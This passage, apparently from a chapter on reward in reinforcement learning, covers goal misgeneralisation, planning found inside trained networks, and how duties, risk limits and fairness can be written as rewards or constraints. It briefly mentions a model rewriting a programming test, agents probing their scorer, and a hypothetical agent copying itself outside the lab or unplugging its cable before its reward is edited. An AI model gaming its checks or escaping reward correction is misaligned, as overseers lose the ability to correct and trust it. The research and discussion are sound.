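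This argument is logically convincing, since an agent shaped by a reward doesn't necessarily pursue it, but it is weaker as a prediction. Turner has since withdrawn one of his supporting arguments, that an agent would form other aims before it learned anything about reward. A language model is trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

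It is hard to tell from a learning agent's behaviour what its goal is. The goal of a model that rewrites a programming test may be reward, or it may be passing the test by any available means. The agents in the July 2026 hacking incident took an interest in their scorer, which could also have served several aims.

Turner also concedes that some algorithms aim at reward. For example, an agent that uses value iteration will cross the world for a large enough reward. But he argues that theorems guaranteeing such behaviour in learning agents require the agents to try a wide range of actions, including disastrous ones, which no sensible real agent would do. A planner with a model, however, can aim at a reward it has never received. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports the writer Gwern's argument that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms treat reward as their target.

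*Two notions of a goal* proposes a compromise. It distinguishes the states an agent pursues, such as eating an ice cream, from the measure it uses to learn which states are worth pursuing. Reward is the measure, and usually not one of the states. An agent that keeps learning needs a common measure of value to decide whether to try something new or stick with what it knows. This argument seems right for an agent that weighs the benefits of exploring, but it applies less well to one that explores by occasionally acting at random, or to a network that no longer learns.

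### Planning by learned values

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, describes an agent that plans deliberately without trying to maximize its reward function. It imagines a course of action and uses a learned value function to estimate how good the result would be. He thinks advanced agents will have to work this way, because nobody could write a reward function that scores an idea as vague as "try to invent a new kind of microscope". AlphaZero already uses learned values to score most of the positions in its search, which reaches actual game results only when a game is nearly over.

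With unlimited experience of a small, unchanging environment, learned values can come to match the reward so closely that the difference doesn't matter, but in a large, changing world where some actions are irreversible, they may never match. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drug, but they act on their learned values, which count against taking it. Some people with an addiction even take a medicine that blocks the drug's effect, so that the reward comes to match their values.

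Such an agent may store its reward function and its planner separately, as the delivery robot does. But its planner uses the value function, which combines the reward with what the agent has learned about its environment. Editing the reward would change the agent's plans only after new experience had changed its values. If the agent plans to copy itself to a computer outside the laboratory, it may do so before the edit takes effect.

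### Goal misgeneralisation

A trained agent can also pursue the wrong goal when the designer gave it the right reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but usually ran past the coin to the end.

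They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent stays competent in a new environment but seems to pursue a different goal from the one its reward expresses. It differs from reward hacking because an agent that misses the coin scores badly on the reward it was given. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour, just as several rewards could explain the courier's trips along the corridor. The learning algorithm had to settle on one goal with no evidence favouring either.

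Other games gave similar results. An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In a game that rewarded opening chests, an agent trained where keys were scarce kept collecting keys it would never need.

Two parts of the CoinRun agent's network learned different goals, so there was no single wrong goal for a designer to find and correct. The *actor* chose actions, while the *critic* estimated values and guided the actor's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got that far. If it had shared the critic's goal, it would have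 stopped at the wall or gone back to it. Inferring the agent's goal from its learned values would therefore have given the wrong answer.

More varied training largely fixes the problem in this game. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. In both cases the designer conveyed the goal by changing the training levels, not the reward function.

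Success rates alone can hide the failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had been moved, but an agent that ignored the coin still got it in 55.50%, by running into it on the way. The standard agent's score is therefore weak evidence that it was pursuing the coin. The paper's method kept training an agent on the new levels without reward feedback, and that agent turned back for coins it had passed. The method needs access to the new levels, so a designer has to know roughly what will change.

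None of these experiments shows that the agents were planning. "Go right" could be a goal that guides a search, or a habit that works on most levels. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out which it is.

### Plans inside trained networks

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible, so planning ahead helps. The network's designers gave it no model of the game but let it do three rounds of internal computation before each move.

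Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers (*linear probes*) on the network's activity to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board. Their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when a route turned out to be blocked. The predicted routes improved when the researchers gave the network extra computation by making the player stand still for the first five moves.

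The stronger evidence comes from changing the plan. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and another 200 in which a box could take a short or a long route to its target. The network normally took the short one. They added a pattern meaning "never" to the network's activity for squares on the short route, and a pattern for the right direction where the long one began. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. The ranges below cover the network's three layers:

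| What they redirected | Success with the probes' patterns | Success with random patterns of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The player's path | 90.1–98.8% | 27.8–33.7% |
| A box's route | 56.2–80.6% | 4.1–31.5% |

This is good evidence that a model-free network can form plans and act on them. It also shows that "model-free" describes how engineers built and trained the agent, not whether it plans internally. But the edits changed only the route, and the network still put the boxes on the targets. To show that the goal is separate too, researchers would have to change where the network tries to put the boxes, then check that it finds a sensible new route without their editing the route as well. The network's layout also matches the board square by square, which makes its plans unusually easy to find. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a few other cases, including a simplified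 Pac-Man, but left open whether general-purpose networks learn to plan in general environments.

An earlier study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), came closer to editing a goal. Ulisse Mini and colleagues examined one of the cheese-seeking networks from the maze experiments and found eleven channels, or sets of internal signals, that tracked the cheese's position. They could send the mouse towards other places by changing these signals, and the network still steered it through the maze. But their control was partial, because the network stored the cheese's position in several places and also had a separate tendency to head for the top right corner.

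Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar when they studied how a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, writes rhyming couplets (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). Before it began a second line, the model had activated internal features for words that could end it, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a different line that led naturally to "green", even though the word didn't rhyme. They had replaced the planned ending, and the model wrote a new line to fit it. But that ending was only a means of finishing the couplet, and the researchers didn't change whatever made the model write one.

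## Can duties, rights and fairness be expressed as rewards?

A designer who can find and edit an agent's goal still has to decide what the goal should be. The designer of a delivery robot may want it to keep its promises, respect people's rights and treat customers fairly, as well as deliver parcels. Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe a growing trend in reinforcement learning to treat moral good and evil as further goals that a user specifies, and so as further entries in the reward. They call the idea sensible but very general. They also point out that moral words differ in structure. "Good" and "bad" come in degrees, with a neutral range between them, but an act is either right or wrong. Rewards also come in degrees, so a designer has to translate a duty into graded terms before including it in the reward. Philosophers have long argued about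 whether that translation is always possible.

### Restating a moral theory as a ranking

To *consequentialise* a moral theory is to restate it as an instruction to bring about the best available outcome, according to some ranking of outcomes. An outcome is everything that would be true if the agent acted, including the act itself. The method, which James Dreier described in 1993, counts whatever the theory treats as relevant to an action among the action's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, for example, a broken promise makes an outcome worse. Portmore argues in *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007) that this works for any plausible theory. The restated theory may give different reasons, as long as it permits and forbids the same acts.

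The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* sets out people's different reasons for restating duties as rankings. Some want a theory that keeps the appeal of maximising the good without the harsher implications of utilitarianism. The philosopher Seth Lazar has a more practical aim, close to a robot designer's. He wants to use decision theory to work out what duties require under uncertainty.

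Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some familiar theories resist the method. He counts a theory as consequentialist if the right acts are always exactly those whose outcomes come top in a single complete ranking of possible worlds. He then proves that a theory passes this test if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Agent neutrality*: if two people face the same possible outcomes, the same choices are right for both.
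- *No moral dilemmas*: at least one option is always right.
- *Dominance*: if one option is right and another wrong in some choice, the wrong one is never right when the other is available.

Agent neutrality requires everyone to have the same aims, so it rules out a duty not to kill one person even to stop somebody else killing two, since that duty gives each person a different aim. A robot's designer can still express such a duty as a reward, because an MDP's reward is already specific to one agent. The reward table can subtract 1 when this robot breaks a promise and nothing when other robots break theirs. The robot then won't break its own promise to stop two others breaking theirs. *Relativized Rankings* (Hammerton 2020) follows the common practice of calling theories that give people different aims consequentialist, while Brown doesn't, but the choice of label doesn't change the rewards.

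The condition on dilemmas matters a little more. Suppose the robot has promised two customers that it will be at their doors at noon. On an absolutist view, whatever it does is wrong. But a finite MDP always has an optimal policy, so any reward will make at least one of the breaches optimal. Martin Peterson has suggested a circular ranking, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so that every option is worse than some other. Numerical values can't represent such a ranking. This may not matter to the robot's designer, since the robot has to do something. But anyone who thinks the robot should apologise afterwards will have to reward apologies too.

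Dominance fails for theories that accept any option that is good enough. In Brown's example, an option is right if it produces at least 80% of the well-being of the best alternative. If the options are worth 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so the option worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the threshold falls to 80, and the options worth 100 and 80 are both right. The reward for the option worth 100 would have to be higher than the reward for the option worth 80 in the first case and equal to it in the second. A designer could include the available options in the state and assign separate rewards for each set of options, but would first have to work out which options in each set are good enough.

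### Breaking one promise to avoid breaking two

Suppose a robot has promised three neighbours, Ada, Ben and Cora, to stay off their flower beds. On Tuesday its battery is low, and it can reach a charger by crossing Ada's bed. If it doesn't, an automatic power-saving routine that the planner can't override will take it across Ben's bed on Wednesday and Cora's on Thursday. Each broken promise carries a penalty of 1, and each day is one step with discount factor γ = 0.9. Crossing Ada's bed gives a total penalty of 1, while avoiding it gives a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so the robot crosses. Raising the penalty to 1,000 multiplies both totals by 1,000, so the robot still crosses.

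Many people would say that the robot owes it to Ada to keep its promise whatever happens later. Hammerton gives a similar case, in which Raskolnikov correctly foresees that he will give in to homicidal urges and kill several people in the next few days unless he kills one person now. Some philosophers, including Portmore, think that he should kill the one, because his aim is to avoid killing and this is the closest he can get. Others, including Frances Kamm, think that he must not. They ask why saving several people from his own future self should justify the murder if saving them from another killer can't.

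An exact planner expects to choose its future actions by the same reward it uses now, so unlike Raskolnikov, it doesn't foresee giving in. Any later breach must come from something it can't control, such as the power-saving routine.

The penalty is also the same no matter who received the promise. Hammerton observes that breaking one promise to someone in order to keep several comparable promises to the same person seems permissible. If Ada owned all three beds, she would presumably want the robot to cross once, but a flat penalty of 1 per breach does not distinguish this case from one with three separate neighbours. In *Constraints You and Your Victims*, Steuwer bases the prohibition on the relation between an agent and its would-be victims, and argues that this explains why people may not minimise even their own violations of rights.

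A steeper discount would keep the robot off Ada's bed. With γ = 0.4, the two later breaches carry a total penalty of 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.56, and even a breach on every later day would bring the total to only 0.67. Below γ = 0.5, one breach now always outweighs any series of later ones at a rate of one a day. But this robot is only putting its breaches off. On Monday, when neither option breaks a promise that day, it would rather arrange to break a promise every day from Wednesday onwards than break a single one on Tuesday. The discount also applies to its parcels, so delivering along the four-step corridor would be worth only 0.64.

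Hammerton describes a more direct repair: make the ranking depend on the time of choice as well as on the agent. On each day, a breach *that day* ranks as worse than any number of breaches on other days. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (2019) discusses the same problem of killing one person to stop oneself killing five, and finds that making the ranking relative only to the agent doesn't solve it.

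Suppose the repair gives a breach today a penalty of 100 and a breach on any other day a penalty of 1, with no discounting. On Monday, the robot prefers one breach on Tuesday, with a penalty of 1, to two later in the week, with a total penalty of 2. On Tuesday, the first breach has a penalty of 100, so the robot prefers the two later ones. Suppose the robot also has a timer that will send it across Ada's bed on Tuesday, and that setting and cancelling the timer each carry a penalty of 0.1. The robot sets the timer on Monday, cancels it on Tuesday, and breaks both promises later in the week. This is 0.2 worse than never touching the timer, by both Monday's ranking and Tuesday's.

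A robot that foresaw the cancellation would look for a timer it couldn't cancel, for the same reason that the other robot unplugged its network cable before its reward changed. Ordinary value iteration can't handle this case either, because the Bellman equation assumes that the choice that is best by tomorrow's standard is also best by today's.

*A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations* (2021) concludes from widely accepted consistency requirements that people have a duty to violate fewer rights now to avoid violating more later. Anyone who accepts those requirements must let the robot cross Ada's bed. But a defender of the constraint can deny that Monday's robot and Tuesday's robot share the aim of keeping the number of breaches low. On that view, the robot has a duty to Ada on Tuesday, and the 0.2 it wastes on the timer is a reason to build robots that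 don't plan around their own duties.

### Prohibitions under risk

Dreier's method covers absolute prohibitions too. The ranking gives the forbidden act a negative weight that takes priority over everything else, so no benefit can make up for it. A large penalty has the same effect as long as the robot knows what each action will do, but problems arise when the permitted route might go wrong.

Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of slipping into the garden on its first step along the corridor, which would end the trip. With a penalty of 1,000 for being in the garden, the corridor is worth

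$$0.99 \times 7.29 - 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = -2.78$$

Standing still is worth 0, so the robot never leaves the depot. With a penalty of 2, the corridor is worth 7.20 and the robot sets off. When nothing can go wrong, both penalties keep the robot out of the garden, so a designer who knows only which acts are forbidden under certainty has no basis for choosing between the penalties. Lazar's project faces the same difficulty, because decision theory can use the ranking only if it includes magnitudes as well as an order.

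In this building, any penalty between 1.80 and 722 makes the robot use the risky corridor and avoid the garden. But both limits rise in proportion to the parcel's value, so a single penalty can work for every delivery only if the most valuable parcel is worth no more than about 400 times the least valuable. If the range is wider, the robot will either enter the garden for the most valuable parcel or refuse to move for the least valuable.

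An infinite penalty makes the robot stand still whenever moving carries any risk. If standing still also carries a risk, say a one-in-a-billion chance that somebody knocks the robot into the garden, both options have a value of minus infinity and the planner can't compare them. The designer could have the robot first minimise its chance of entering the garden and consider deliveries only to break ties, but it would still stay in the depot, where that chance is lowest.

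*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) describes a problem with applying absolute prohibitions under uncertainty. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. He may be doing it on purpose, or he may be innocent. Someone who holds that it is always wrong to kill the innocent has to say how likely his innocence must be before the prohibition applies. One answer is to set a threshold, such as permitting the shot if the chance that he is innocent is below 5% and forbidding it otherwise. Now suppose there are two such skiers on different slopes, each with an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Each shot is permissible, but the chance that the two shots kill at least one innocent person is 7.8%, so the threshold forbids the pair.

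The delivery robot meets the same problem in its ordinary work. If the designer allows risks of up to 2%, a single corridor trip with a 1% risk is acceptable, but three trips carry a risk of 2.97%, and 250 trips a risk of 92%. Limiting the risk for the whole year would end deliveries after the second trip. If the limit applies to each action instead, the planner can avoid it by crossing a slippery stretch with a 3% risk in two steps of 1.5%. A reward that penalises any action with a risk above 2% also has to contain the transition probabilities, so the designer can't write it without knowing the environment.

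The obvious alternative is to assign the risk a large but finite penalty and accept that a large enough benefit would justify entering the garden. Most engineers would probably do this, but it means that entering is no longer prohibited.

### Equal claims and fair chances

A robot has one dose of a medicine left, and Ann and Ben need it equally. Many people think the robot should toss a coin rather than just give the dose to Ann. But if the reward is 1 whoever gets the dose, both options have an expected reward of 1, so an agent that maximises expected reward has no reason to prefer the toss.

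Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967 against a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences fit expected-utility theory, that the group's do too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Skalse and Abate describe their result on combining several rewards, which allows only weighted sums, as the reinforcement-learning counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem. Their result doesn't follow directly from his theorem, because Harsanyi considers every possible lottery, while an agent's policies can produce only some lotteries over trajectories.

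Diamond rejected the assumption that the group's preferences fit expected utility. The independence axiom implies that the toss is only as good as giving the dose directly to Ann, but Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a chance.

Changing how the reward adds up people's welfare doesn't make the robot prefer the toss if the change applies to final outcomes. Suppose the reward adds the square roots of each person's welfare, to favour equality. It is then √1 + √0 = 1 whether Ann or Ben gets the dose, so the toss is also worth 1. Taking the square root of each person's *chance* of getting the dose does favour the toss, which scores √½ + √½ = 1.41. But if Ann wins the toss, her chance becomes 1 and Ben's becomes 0, for a score of 1. Another toss would again score 1.41, so the robot keeps tossing and never hands over the dose.

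In 1989 the economist Mark Machina answered a similar objection by describing a mother who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat. When the losing child asks for another toss, she can reply that he has already had his chance. The robot can follow her example only if its state records that a fair toss has taken place.

### Values without a common scale

A robot in a care home has to decide whether to leave a resident alone, as she has asked, or check on her health. One of her relatives may think that neither option is better, but that they aren't equally good either. The philosopher Joseph Raz would call the options incommensurable if slightly improving one, such as by closing her door for a little more privacy, didn't make it better than the other. Ruth Chang thinks that such options may be comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

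A single number per option cannot represent either view. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize the usual practice of representing human values as a utility function partly for this reason. They would rather align an AI system with normative standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, than with anyone's preferences.

A designer can leave the ranking incomplete by giving the planner a range of rewards. Let privacy have any weight $w$ from 0.3 to 0.7 and safety a weight of 1 − $w$:

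| Option | Privacy | Safety | Value at $w$ = 0.3 | Value at $w$ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 10 | 0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Leave her alone and close the door | 11 | 0 | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| Check on her | 0 | 10 | 7.0 | 3.0 |

Closing the door beats leaving it open at every weight, but it doesn't beat checking at every weight. The planner can rule out leaving the door open and return the other two options. Brown argues that both are permissible because an option that is no worse than any other is one of the best.

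The planner now returns a set of options instead of one, and the robot has to choose from it more than once. Suppose the robot first decides to close the door, then switches to checking, and then, when closing the door is no longer possible, switches to leaving her alone with the door open. Neither switch is to an option that is worse at every weight, but the robot ends up with one that is worse than closing the door at every weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes how some preference structures can lead to a series of decisions that serves a person's own lasting concerns very badly. The robot could avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already passed up, but it would have to remember those options. Using a single weight would also avoid the problem, which is a practical reason to pick one but doesn't show that the relative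 was wrong to refuse.

### Describing outcomes more fully

Defenders of expected utility have a general reply to Diamond, which John Broome developed in *Weighing Goods* (1991). The description "Ann gets the dose" omits how she got it. If Ann gets it after a fair toss, nobody is treated unfairly, but if she gets it without one, Ben is. These are different outcomes, so a utility function can give them different values. If it subtracts 0.2 when the robot skips a toss between equal claimants, giving the dose straight to Ann is worth 0.8, while the toss is worth 1. The independence axiom no longer applies, because the toss isn't a mixture of the two direct gifts.

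How far this reply can go depends on the requirement. The table compares a Markov reward on the original states with a utility function that scores whole histories and doesn't change over time:

| Requirement | Markov reward on the original states | Fixed utility function on histories |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the garden on days with a promise | Can't express it | Can express it |
| Don't break one promise now to break fewer overall | Only by steep discounting | Can't, if the same two histories change places from Monday to Tuesday |
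| Never enter the garden for any gain, but accept small risks | Can't, if gains have no limit | Can't, unless histories record the size of each risk |
| Give equal claimants an equal chance | Can't express it | Can if the toss is an event in the history, but not if the policy randomises without a trace |
| Treat two values as incommensurable | Can't express it | Can't express it |

The promise that depends on the day is a problem only for Markov reward, as is the fair toss if the robot uses a real coin. A larger state solves both. The other three problems arise for any expected-utility objective. More detailed descriptions can avoid the conflicts over later breaches and small risks by distinguishing acts that the objective had treated alike. They can't help with incommensurable values, because no amount of detail about two options can create a ranking that the person rejects.

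Fuller descriptions of outcomes also need a limit. If any difference can make two outcomes distinct, then every pattern of choice maximises some utility function, and the axioms rule out nothing. Broome proposes distinguishing outcomes only where they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This seems the right kind of limit, but applying it requires judging which preferences are rational. A designer who puts "without a fair toss" into the reward must already have decided that fairness matters here and that the colour of the coin doesn't.

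The size of the penalty is also a moral judgement. If the dose is worth 1 to Ann and a smaller amount $b$ to Ben, a toss is worth (1 + $b$)/2, and giving the dose straight to Ann is worth 0.8, provided the penalty still applies. The robot tosses the coin whenever $b$ is above 0.6. Choosing a penalty of 0.2 therefore means deciding how unequal two claims can be before the person with the stronger one should get the dose without a toss.

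Critics of consequentialising have long made a related complaint. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross argued that even if broken promises are bad, they are bad because breaking promises is wrong, so their badness can't explain the wrongness. The most reliable way to consequentialise a theory is to rank the outcome of every permitted act above the outcomes of the forbidden ones. This rather supports the critics, because anyone who does it needs the theory's verdicts before writing the ranking, just as Alice needed the whole policy before she could reward each prescribed action. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) goes further and denies that even Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics can be consequentialised.

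The complaint has less force against a reward that assigns weights to a few morally important features than against one that lists verdicts. Once a designer has set penalties for unfairness, broken promises and late parcels, the planner can work out what to do in thousands of situations that the designer never considered. But it will also use the descriptions of these features in ways the designer didn't intend. Suppose the robot's reward for Ada's flower bed penalises only the breaches that its planner chooses, so that it won't cross her bed to prevent the power-saving routine from crossing two others. The robot then has no reason to keep its battery charged, and may let it run down so that the routine takes the short cut.

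The choice between a penalty and a bonus matters even when both seem to express the same concern. When Ann and Ben are both waiting, the robot tosses the coin whether it receives a penalty of 0.2 for skipping a fair toss or a bonus of 0.2 for holding one. Now suppose that Ann is waiting alone, Ben will arrive one step later, and γ = 0.9. Giving Ann the dose at once is worth 1 in either case. Waiting to hold a toss is worth 0.9 with the penalty but 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 with the bonus, so the bonus makes the robot withhold the medicine from Ann until Ben arrives.

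## Should moral requirements go into the reward or into the planner?

Suppose the garden penalty is 3 and the firm doubles the delivery robot's reward for a parcel from 10 to 20. The garden route is now worth −3 + 0.9 × 20 = 15 and the four-step corridor 0.9³ × 20 = 14.58, so the robot goes back to crossing the garden, although nobody changed the penalty or decided that the flowers matter less. If the penalty was meant to weigh the damage against the value of deliveries, the robot is right to accept the damage for a more valuable parcel. If the designer meant it as a requirement to stay out of the garden, the penalty has to rise above 3.42, and somebody has to remember to raise it again whenever the other rewards change.

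Engineers have tried putting moral requirements in the reward, in the agent's uncertainty about the reward, in the planner, and in a second policy that can take over from the first. In each case, somebody has to decide how much task performance the agent may give up to meet those requirements, but the form of that decision and the knowledge it requires depend on where the requirements are placed.

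### Finding a large enough weight

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, automate the choice of the penalty's size. They start with three rewards. $R_0$ covers the agent's own task, $R_N$ gives negative numbers for breaking norms, and $R_E$ gives positive numbers for praiseworthy acts. A policy is *ethical* if no other policy does better on either $R_N$ or $R_E$. It is *ethical-optimal* if it also earns the most $R_0$ of all the ethical policies. The agent learns from a single reward,

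$$R_0 + w\,(R_N + R_E)$$

and the designer needs a weight $w$ for which every optimal policy is ethical-optimal.

Such a weight always exists in a finite MDP if at least one policy is ethical. Any unethical policy has a lower total of $R_N + R_E$ than an ethical one, so a large enough $w$ makes it score worse than the ethical one. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so a single $w$ can be large enough for all the unethical ones. To find it, the algorithm computes the policies that are optimal for at least one value of $w$, picks out the ethical ones, and solves a set of inequalities for $w$.

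Their example is a game in which rubbish blocks an agent's way. The agent earns 20 at its destination and −1 elsewhere. Throwing the rubbish at another agent costs 10 on the norms, and pushing it into a bin earns 10 for praiseworthy conduct. Three policies are optimal for some weight:

| What the agent does with the rubbish | Task value | Norm value | Praiseworthy value | Optimal when $w$ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
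| Throws it at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | Below 0.24 |
| Avoids hitting anyone, but doesn't use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Puts it in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

With a weight of 0.71, a Q-learning agent learned to take the rubbish to the bin. The table shows the designer what each range of weights leads to. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew et al., 2024) recommends keeping rewards separate in this way when values or groups of people conflict.

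The weight is valid only for the model used to calculate it. If the task rewards are multiplied by ten, the threshold rises to 7. At the old weight of 0.71, throwing the rubbish is then worth 39.6, compared with 22.7 for the middle policy and 7.6 for using the bin. The algorithm also takes the transition probabilities as an input, so the designer has to know the environment and repeat the calculation when it changes. A designer who doesn't know the environment could try a very large weight instead, which would work for a garden and a corridor where nothing goes wrong.

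It would not work if the robot might slip into the garden from the corridor. The only ethical policy by the definition above would then be to stay in the depot, and the algorithm would return a weight large enough to keep the robot there. The guarantee is sound, but the definition of "ethical" does not allow for acceptable risk.

The condition that an ethical policy exists can also fail. Suppose a cat is stuck in the flower bed, and the designer counts rescuing it as praiseworthy and entering the garden as a breach. The policy that does best on $R_E$ does worse than others on $R_N$, so no policy is ethical and the theorem doesn't apply. The designer has to decide whether the cat matters more than the flowers, which is the sort of question the weight was supposed to settle. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu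 and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several values that the designer has ranked. In its example, a vehicle behaves differently depending on the ranking of safety, comfort and achievement (the vehicle's own objective).

### Moral rewards for language models

The same approach can train a language model. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, fine-tuned models with explicit moral rewards instead of people's ratings, because ratings leave the values behind them unstated. The models played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0.

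Defecting gives a player a payoff 1 higher than cooperating in that round, whatever the other player does. A utilitarian reward that adds up both players' payoffs favours cooperating instead, since cooperating raises the total by 2 in either case. A deontological reward might penalise defecting against someone who cooperated last time. If the designer adds that penalty to the player's own payoff, it has to exceed 1 to outweigh the immediate gain from defecting. The weighting problem therefore returns, though it is easy to solve with payoffs this simple.

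Tennant and colleagues report that moral fine-tuning could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some moral strategies carried over to other games of the same kind. *MoralReason* (2025) questions how much the second result proves, because the training was long and the test games resembled the training game. It also objects that the rewards depend only on the model's choices, not on the reasoning that led to them. A utilitarian reward is easy to write when the game states everyone's payoff, but outside such games someone has to estimate how each act affects each person.

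*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan et al., 2023) also measured what happens when nobody adds a moral reward. It introduced the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, built from 134 text adventure games with scenes labelled for harms such as deception. The paper tested agents that are now several generations old and found that those trained to score points tended to behave less ethically. Prompting language models to act morally reduced the harm, as did lowering the probability of actions that a classifier judged immoral, though there was usually some trade-off with points.

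*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tests later models in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in a public goods game, where each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pot. The games come with a moral context, and acting morally can put an agent at a disadvantage. The models often failed to act on this context even though it was spelled out, especially when doing so would lower their payoff. The study predates the models of 2026 and can't show how they would behave. It does illustrate that a moral instruction in a prompt, unlike a moral reward, doesn't specify how much payoff the agent should give up, so the model's earlier training determines how much.

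### Learning which reward is right

A designer who is unsure what morality requires can leave the agent to find out. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) treats the correct moral reward as a hidden part of the state, much as an assistance game does, which makes the problem a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP). The agent learns about the reward from observations such as answers to questions.

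One of their examples is Cake or Death, a deliberately absurd dilemma from Stuart Armstrong. The agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake people cakes or kill them. It can bake a cake for one person, kill three people, or ask which is right before acting. Baking is worth 1 if baking is right, killing is worth 3 if killing is right, the wrong choice is worth 0, and asking carries no penalty.

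| Plan | If baking is right | If killing is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is right | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The agent asks. Unlike the child choosing a career, it gains nothing by avoiding the answer, because the correct reward is a fixed fact.

But asking is better than killing by only 0.5. If asking a question lowers the reward by more than that, the agent kills three people without asking. If it can't ask at all, it kills whenever it thinks the probability that killing is right is above one in four. The agent behaves this way because the calculation puts the rewards of 1 and 3 on a common scale. If the designer divides the killing reward by ten, that reward still favours the same acts, but the averages become 0.5 for baking and 0.15 for killing. The designer now has to weigh one view of morality against another instead of weighing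 morality against parcels, and an answer to "which is right?" doesn't settle how large one view's rewards should be relative to the other's.

Abel and colleagues argue that such an agent would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are unethical, because it weighs the likely harm of gathering information against the benefit. This is correct if the agent already thinks the experiments may well be terrible, which depends on the initial probabilities the designer gives it. The designer also has to specify how people's answers relate to the truth. Abel and colleagues list two open problems, how to handle teachers who disagree and how to approximate the best plan, since solving POMDPs exactly is intractable even when the number of steps is limited.

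### Restricting the permitted policies

A *constrained MDP* leaves the task reward alone and limits the expected total of some cost $C$. In terms of the occupancy measure $x$, the planner solves

$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,R(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,C(s,a) \le \tau$$

For the delivery robot, let $C$ be 1 for entering the garden and 0 for everything else. With a limit of τ = 0, the robot takes the corridor whether the parcel is worth 10, 20 or 20 million. The weighting problem disappears because the planner never adds the parcel's value to the garden's.

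The limit cuts off part of the set of possible occupancy measures, and the planner picks the point with the highest value in what remains. The cut can create new corners. With τ = 0.5, the robot's line segment ends at its original midpoint, where the robot tosses a fair coin at the depot to choose its route. This policy is worth 8.145, more than any other permitted policy, although no reward on the robot's states could make it better than both fixed routes.

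Linear programming also gives the limit a *shadow price*, which is how much the return would rise if the limit allowed one more crossing. At τ = 0.5 this is 1.71, the same as the penalty at which both routes give a reward-maximising robot equal return. If the parcel's value doubles, the shadow price doubles too. The planner in effect calculates the penalty from its own map, whereas Rodriguez-Soto's method has to calculate it before the agent starts learning.

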